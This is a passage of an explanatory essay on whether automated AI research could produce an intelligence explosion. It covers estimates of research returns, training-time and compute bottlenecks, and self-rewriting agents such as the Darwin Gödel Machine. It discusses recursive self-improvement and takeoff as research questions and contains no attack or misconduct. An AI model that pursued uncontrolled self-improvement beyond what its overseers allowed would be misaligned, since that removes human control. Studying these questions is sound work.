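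An r of exactly 1 lies between the two and would be an odd coincidence if nobody were aiming for it. Forethought suggests that people might keep r near 1 by adding barriers when AI seems to be moving too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply it does so. An r of 1.5 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, as in the table, or from λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04. In the second case, each doubling takes 98.6% as long as the last, and the 93 months become about 73 years.

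### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from two growth rates. If efficiency and research labour have both been growing steadily, then λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, since otherwise the growth of efficiency would be speeding up or slowing down. Rearranging gives

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

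This works for research by humans, so it is possible to estimate r before AI takes over the research.

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares growth with research effort in several industries. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which is estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. The 2017 working-paper version reports that research productivity fell by about 5% a year in raising crop yields and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the firms examined. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

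These results show that β is above 0, but they don't show that r is below 1. Chips are the clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5. Ideas for better chips were getting much harder to find, but returns were still high enough for a fully automated loop to accelerate, if nothing else had held it back. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of only 0.27.

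*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) includes that last calculation in a survey of ways to estimate r. A more careful method by Bloom and colleagues gives 0.32. But Erdil and colleagues found the data much weaker than such a figure suggests. When they fitted Jones's equation to the US economy, they could not rule out that λ was 0, which would mean that extra researchers had made no difference to productivity. In six of the 100 artificial samples they drew from the data, λ was negative, which would mean that research slowed progress.

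It is almost impossible to separate λ from β, partly because research effort and productivity both rose smoothly over the period, with a correlation of 0.974. By their calculation, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. The ratio r is easier to estimate if one assumes that research drives productivity. But λ and β also determine how sharply a loop would accelerate, and the data provide very little information about either of them individually.

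Most central estimates of r for software and AI fall between 0.8 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several, including one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Forethought reports others from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
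| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – | Forethought |

The last figure is especially rough. Forethought got it by dividing the median improvement in a large set of algorithms (28% a year) by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7% a year).

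To get an overall figure for AI, Forethought starts from the efficiency estimates and raises them by up to a factor of two for techniques such as fine-tuning and better harnesses, whose benefits multiply those of better training. It raises them by up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought then halves to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments, while a self-improvement loop running on a fixed set of chips would not. These adjustments are all judgements, and together they change the estimate about as much as the data do.

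Research effort is hard to measure, which weakens all such estimates. For a chess program, the relevant researchers might be the few people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster when a field is young, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Ideas also come from outside the field. Stockfish, the open-source program behind the chess estimate, suddenly became more efficient in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, which chess programmers hadn't had to invent. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up because they couldn't work out how to add up research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

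The growth of AI efficiency is just as uncertain. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a given score on a graduate-level science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. At the other extreme, one study retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Nobody knows how many more such changes researchers could find with a fixed stock of chips.

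Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the recent past. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, since it must be 0 once AI software is as good as the hardware allows. If the first AI systems to automate research are far below that limit, r could stay above 1 for a long time. The ranges for computer vision and chess include values above and below 1, so the evidence so far doesn't show whether a fully automated loop would speed up or slow down.

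### Improvement in steps

In Jones's equation, every small gain in efficiency takes effect immediately. In practice, the feedback loop runs in discrete cycles, and Ord argues that the length of each cycle, called the generation time, changes what a growth exponent above 1 implies.

If every loop takes one month, only 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is. For example, if each loop adds the square of the current efficiency, the continuous equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The step-by-step version grows doubly exponentially, which is extremely fast, but it stays finite at every date. The same is true if the loops get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

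Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many circuits fit into a finite time. The time per circuit must therefore fall towards zero, and fast enough for the total to stay finite. Circuits that take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two months. If they instead take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no such date.

If the times taken by all the circuits add up to a finite total, capability can reach infinity in a finite time as long as the gains add up without limit. Each gain can be the same size as the last, or even slightly smaller. Ord compares two loops to show that the timing matters more than the size of the gains. In the first, the nth circuit takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, the nth circuit takes 1/n^1.01 and adds just 1/n.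 Only the second loop reaches infinity in a finite time.

Solomonoff's speed explosion, with its doublings after 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, meets both conditions and reaches infinity at 4 years. If no doubling could take less than 6 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips, speed would never reach infinity, but it would still grow quickly. The first three doublings would be unchanged, but the fourth would take 6 months instead of 3, as would every doubling after it. Computing would be 16 times as fast at the end of year 4 as at the start, and would then grow exponentially, becoming four times faster every year. By the end of year 10, the total gain would be about 65,000-fold.

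Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely, and sketches how an intelligence explosion might then unfold. Progress would start exponential at human speed. It would accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the technology approached its limits. The smooth equation might fit the accelerating phase well but be wrong about how that phase ends.

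The floor also affects the worked example. In the first case in the table, the doubling time falls to 3 months at around month 70. If a new generation of AI takes 3 months to produce, each generation after that date would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last to keep up with the curve. That might happen for a while, but the gain required from each generation would keep growing.

This makes an intelligence explosion harder to recognise from data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would stay finite at every date, whereas in the simple equation a rising growth rate always leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An r above 1 is still evidence of acceleration, but how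 far the generation time can fall also matters. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it.

### The time it takes to train a model

The most obvious lower limit on generation time is the time it takes to train a model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimated that training a leading model took about three months and that major releases were one to two years apart. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, a laboratory could produce only about four generations a year.

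Laboratories might get round this by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory normally trains a more capable model in the same time. It could instead train an equally capable model in half the time, or do some of each. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain cuts the run to a third of its length and leaves a factor of ten for improving the model.

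The research note estimates the delay this would cause. In its central case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve the training time, which takes one more doubling, for a total of six. The first case in the table above also assumes that the pace doubles every five doublings, and changing that to six moves its end point from about 93 months to 110. This delay of nearly 20% agrees with the note's estimate.

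Retraining slows progress much more if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. If the pace would have doubled with every doubling of software, it now takes two doublings of software to double the pace. The calculation also assumes that developers can spread training across enough chips. If they can't, the slowdown could be much greater.

A second calculation in the retraining note gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI suddenly takes over all the research when a training run still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times faster than in 2025. In one typical case, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if training runs start at 30 days. The first calculation gives a shorter delay because it assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, so retraining would matter most if automation arrived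 abruptly.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, also tried a version of their model in which some progress is used to speed up training, and their main conclusion did not change.

Developers can also get around the problem by improving AI without training a new model. They can write better instructions, build a better harness, fine-tune an existing model or make it cheaper to run. These loops can take days or less. Forethought points out that laboratories choose how long to train for, and that long runs would make less sense if models went out of date within weeks. More speculatively, AI researchers might find a new approach that needs far less training.

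Ord doubts that the quick loops can go far by themselves. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness will probably find some improvements, but they are likely to run out if the model inside stays the same. Forethought suggests that if each training run is somewhat shorter than the last, run length could eventually approach zero, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum. Both can accept that progress would accelerate for a while. They differ over whether it would keep accelerating or settle into fast exponential growth.

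### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Jones's equation L = C × A also treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match one strong researcher. It therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds that implausible. The same objection applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher, which might write a great deal of code and run many experiments without having the key idea.

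The earlier dispute over copies of the engineer Ava was about whether identical researchers would all think alike. Tadepalli's objection would apply even if the copies were as varied as people, because some research may be beyond all of them.

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks and gives AI progress two separate effects. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

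In this model, improving efficiency or capability alone is not enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the rest must still wait for people. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Thorstad's example of a program with one slow part is much the same. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the laboratory doesn't gain the additional AI labour that comes from efficiency improvements, so it must spread the same chips more thinly.

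The single condition that r must be above 1 therefore becomes two. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the research ceiling, which is the most research that unlimited AI labour could achieve while some tasks still need humans. How much the ceiling rises with each doubling depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks and on how easily some tasks can replace others (the elasticity of substitution). In the long run, whichever of the two grows less per doubling determines whether progress accelerates. The model never reaches full automation, because some human tasks always remain, but growth can still accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks fast enough.

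Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is efficiency growth of 0.92 divided by research staff growth of 0.86, both measured per year on a logarithmic scale.

Estimating the return on capability takes more steps, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. The calculation includes only 46% of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from training with more compute. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

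Both central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only slightly above it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect only how much published estimates disagree. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the calculation combined.

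The distinction weakens part of Forethought's case. Forethought counts a new capability as a "doubling" of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling efficiency would, so new capabilities can raise its single r. In Tadepalli's model, the ability to do more kinds of task cannot make up for slow progress in efficiency. But Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as efficiency, so some of what Forethought adds for capability would still count as efficiency in that model.

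This choice leaves a gap in Tadepalli's own model. An AI with far better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would count only as a more efficient worker at choosing research directions. Under the model, enough ordinary judgement could replace it. This is the same assumption made about Radford and the students, but applied to one task instead of to research as a whole. Some forecasts of very rapid progress rely on this kind of superhuman judgement.

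The data also don't cover the same period, since the figures for research staff start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The time horizon is measured on tasks that people can define and score, but research may include long tasks of a different kind. The model also leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments.

Ord describes models like Jones's as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, not just more efficient. That is reasonable if AI can already do every research task as well as people can, as those models assume. It is not safe to assume before then, because progress can slow for lack of capability even while efficiency rises quickly. If AI did take over every task, the human bottleneck in Tadepalli's equations would disappear, and the outcome would depend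 only on the return on efficiency.

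## Limits set by compute, data and human labour

The condition that r must be above 1 treats research labour as the only input to research. AI systems doing research also need chips for experiments, data to train on and, for now, human help. Premise 5 of the takeoff argument is that none of these holds back self-improvement.

### How a bottleneck works

An input is a bottleneck when adding more of everything else achieves little. The bottleneck is tighter when other inputs can't easily replace it. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

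A standard formula combines compute, K, and labour, L. With equal weights on the two, it is

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose compute is fixed at 1, and labour and output both start at 1. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L), where L is labour. A hundredfold rise in labour then multiplies output by only 1.98, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If σ is 2, output is (½ + ½√L)², and the same rise multiplies it by about 30.

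| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a fully automated loop with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling. The loop speeds up at first and then slows down, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort can hardly grow. It could avoid this slowdown only if software progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

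If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r has to be multiplied by labour's weight in the formula. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put that weight at about one-third, because they think compute accounts for about two-thirds of what laboratories spend on research. That divides every estimate of r by three. For example, the central figure for language models in the earlier table falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

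Economists have mostly found elasticities below 1 in other industries. Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, a value that would limit AI research to about five times its present pace if it applied there. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such estimates are a poor guide to AI because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and a takeoff could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

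Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so that compute would make little difference until labour had grown more than a thousandfold. That seems a little generous, because with a thousand times the labour, the formula gives about 10 times the output if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for 27 company-years in all, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as relative prices changed. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula above implies

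log(compute per employee) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ. Each company gets its own constant, to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The slope of log compute per employee against the log of wages relative to the price of compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so when relative wages doubled, compute per employee rose about sixfold. On this evidence compute and labour are substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips need not stop recursive self-improvement.

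The result reverses if progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment used more compute over time. In their second model, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, so labour became relatively cheap. Its share of spending still fell, which suggests that companies could not replace experiments with labour. In the first model, labour had become relatively expensive, so the same fall in its share suggested that companies were replacing it with compute.

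The second model's estimate of the elasticity σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Choosing between the models is hard. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, yet it fell sharply.

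The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

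The models still gave contrasting results when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, used only data from 2020 onwards, or looked at DeepMind alone. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first model's estimate to 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements. If the two have equal weights, output could still rise more than 300-fold before reaching its ceiling.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They say the data are poor and that it is unclear whether larger models need more compute for experiments. Their preferred test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

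### Progress that depended on scale

Compute may also matter because some software improvements help mainly in large training runs. Part of what looks like progress in ideas may therefore have come from buying more chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by measuring how much compute small language models needed to reach the same accuracy with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the innovations together improved it 7.9-fold, well short of the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Yet a widely used estimate of the efficiency gain across the whole field between 2012 and 2023 is 22,000-fold.

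Much of the gap closes at larger scales. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began to replace an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. In the experiments, its advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy but 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. (The figure of 6,930 in the previous section comes from an earlier version of their study.) The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the discovery that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

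The measured rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency depends on the design used as the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps one modern design and trains it with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models appear to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM. They show no gain when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, because the developer's design has not changed.

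Estimates of r usually credit all measured progress to research effort. A self-improvement loop without new hardware would have plenty of research effort but no growth in training compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if progress would have been half as fast with training compute held constant, r should be half as large. It adds that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

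Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, improving algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but improving it further has no effect unless training compute also increases.

The evidence for scale-dependence relies on a very long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 training compute to which the study extrapolates. The study also leaves out later advances, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

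The pattern may also have arisen because laboratories expected to have more compute each year, which gave them good reason to look for methods that suit large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that make better use of small runs, and might find plenty. Epoch AI's Anson Ho is sceptical in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and asks why nobody has found them already. Academic laboratories have few chips and have long had a reason to look, so their record would be a useful test of whether such methods exist.

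Ho also thinks that software progress has been closer to tenfold a year than to the threefold that many estimates of r assume. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, that correction would roughly double it. Scale-dependence has the opposite effect. On balance, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but does not rule it out.

### Progress that came from better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains most of the gains usually credited to algorithms. Developers once trained models on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models and tailor the mixture to the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have started to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

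Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the effects of better data and better model designs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, less than the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

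Patel and Han warn against concluding that design work hardly mattered. Much of it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't detect. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn poor text as well as good.

Progress from better data helps a self-improvement loop running on fixed chips in some ways. It may depend less on scale, and AI researchers could automate much of the work by training small models on different selections of text and keeping the best selections. But most of the collections in the experiment come from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed stock of text can produce only limited gains.

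Forethought describes two further obstacles. First, developers have so far mostly improved their data by bringing it closer to the level of the best human experts, for instance by paying former bankers to build example financial models. Above that level there is nobody to copy, so AI has to spend time and compute creating better examples than any that exist. Second, much of AI's skill in today's methods comes from millions of human-written explanations and programs, which won't exist for a new method that AI invents.

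Forethought expects these obstacles to slow every step by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. In the earlier worked example, making each doubling take 50% longer would move the end point from about 93 months to 140, but each doubling would still be shorter than the last. This argument holds only if the proportional slowdown stays the same. If better-than-human data becomes harder to produce with every round, the slowdown grows and could outweigh the acceleration.

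### Work that AI cannot speed up

People remain a bottleneck as long as some research tasks need them. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution between human and AI tasks is 0.5, the maximum speed-up is 1 divided by the human share of the work, as in Thorstad's example of a program with one slow part. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% would raise the limit from 10-fold to 20-fold. Choosing which ideas to pursue may be among the last tasks to be automated, although AI's research judgement has been improving.

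A similar limit applies to the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially accounts for half the cost, making the one AI can improve 10 times cheaper makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times cheaper raises that figure to 1.98, and the figure can never exceed 2. These results match those for an elasticity of 0.5 because adding two costs has the same mathematical form.

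The result is a temporary growth spurt. While the second process still uses a large share of the resources, each improvement to it produces a noticeably better AI, which finds the next improvement sooner, so progress can accelerate. Once the second process needs almost no resources, the first uses nearly all of them and progress stalls, unless AI learns to improve the first process too. A spurt also ends when the process that AI is improving nears its maximum efficiency.

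Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as writing code that makes a trained model run faster. A new network design is harder to check because testing it properly can take a large training run. Early acceleration in easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence that the whole self-improvement loop will keep accelerating.

### Getting more from the same chips

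Laboratories could use less compute by running smaller experiments and extrapolating the results to full size, choosing experiments more carefully, and stopping unpromising ones early. Davidson argues that abundant AI labour would make all of this much easier. Limited compute would stop recursive self-improvement only if it ruled out every such workaround.

Small experiments are of limited use because some techniques work differently at different scales. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory limited to models of that size might have dropped one of the most valuable ideas of recent years.

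Davidson's best argument is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck. The elasticity drops out of the calculation, and the condition is again that r is above 1.

This doesn't work if the experiments have to be close in size to the largest training run. If total compute is fixed, so is the number of such experiments, however efficient the software becomes. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress did not slow down. This is good but not decisive evidence against a very tight bottleneck, because a leading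 laboratory could have kept up its number of experiments by spending more, and larger training runs may themselves have produced some of the progress.

Lower running costs create another feedback loop. If AI finds ways to run models more cheaply, the laboratory can use more AI labour to improve training methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the main loop could not do so alone.

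Evidence from METR suggests that this extra loop is currently weak. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns on their work fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but if it is typical, many more hours of work by the same agents would have added little.

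### Buying more chips

A laboratory can also relax the limit by selling its AI's services and spending the money on compute. In the formula above, doubling both labour and compute doubles output whatever the elasticity, so the ceiling rises in proportion to the stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, even a laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 could expand its research about 3.3-fold a year, provided its share of the chips held steady and its labour grew as fast.

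This loop can run even without better algorithms. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more training compute, which produces more capable AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between different fields of research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but that condition is demanding because so much depends on the last tasks left to people.

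The loop is slower than one that runs on software alone because each cycle depends on the physical economy. Customers have to adopt the new AI and pay for it, and suppliers have to build chip factories, data centres and power stations. The time between AI generations therefore depends on construction as well as research. Investors can shorten the wait by paying in advance, and they already provide most of what AI laboratories spend, but they will do so only while they expect revenue to follow.

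It also depends on many organisations outside the laboratory, any of which can interrupt it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to at least 20 data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The size of the economy sets a further limit. Spending on chips cannot keep multiplying for long while the rest of the economy grows by a few per cent a year, so AI would eventually have to raise economic output enough to pay for its own expansion.

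## Programs that rewrite their own code

Self-improvement loops already exist on a much smaller scale than a whole AI laboratory. Since 2025, researchers have built several programs that edit their own code, test the result and edit it again. Some made large gains within days, but none has led to a takeoff. To see why, it helps to ask what each system changes, who supplies its measure of success, and whether its changes make it better at making further changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, uses a similar classification.

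### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an ideal self-rewriting program, which can change any of its own code, but only once it has proved that the change would help. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, Schmidhuber explains that the machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial software and whatever its designers know about its environment. The user adds a goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. A part of the program called the proof searcher then works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. When it finds a valid proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine switches to the new code.

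This condition is stricter than it sounds, because the machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber argues that this prevents it from getting stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse but a large one would help. The proof searcher is part of the code too, so the machine can also improve how it searches for improvements.

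Such proofs are out of practical reach for a modern AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps depends on how developers trained the model and on the task, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to establish how a model with billions of weights would respond to the new tool, on tasks that nobody has described in axioms. Better theorem-proving software wouldn't be enough, because nobody can yet write down the statement it would have to prove.

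### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with experiment. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
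2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

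The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software and hidden tests check the fix. In step 1, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. The rule therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

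After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the original. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, and had learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, including on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

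| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The fourth row is the control run without self-modification. The original agent did all the editing, so improvements to later agents never fed back into the editing. The run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, at a cost of about $10,000. So roughly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain needed no self-improvement. The remaining 11 points cost about $12,000 more. Self-modification also added little without a good way of choosing parents, since the version that always picked the best agent did barely better than the control.

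There is some evidence that the agents became better at editing themselves. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the control.

The system rewrote only the harness. The language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same. A better harness can also help a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the original harness and 59.5% with the one that had evolved on SWE-bench. But the harness that had evolved on Polyglot, where the agents ran on a different model, added only about one point when the researchers switched to either version of Claude.

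### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

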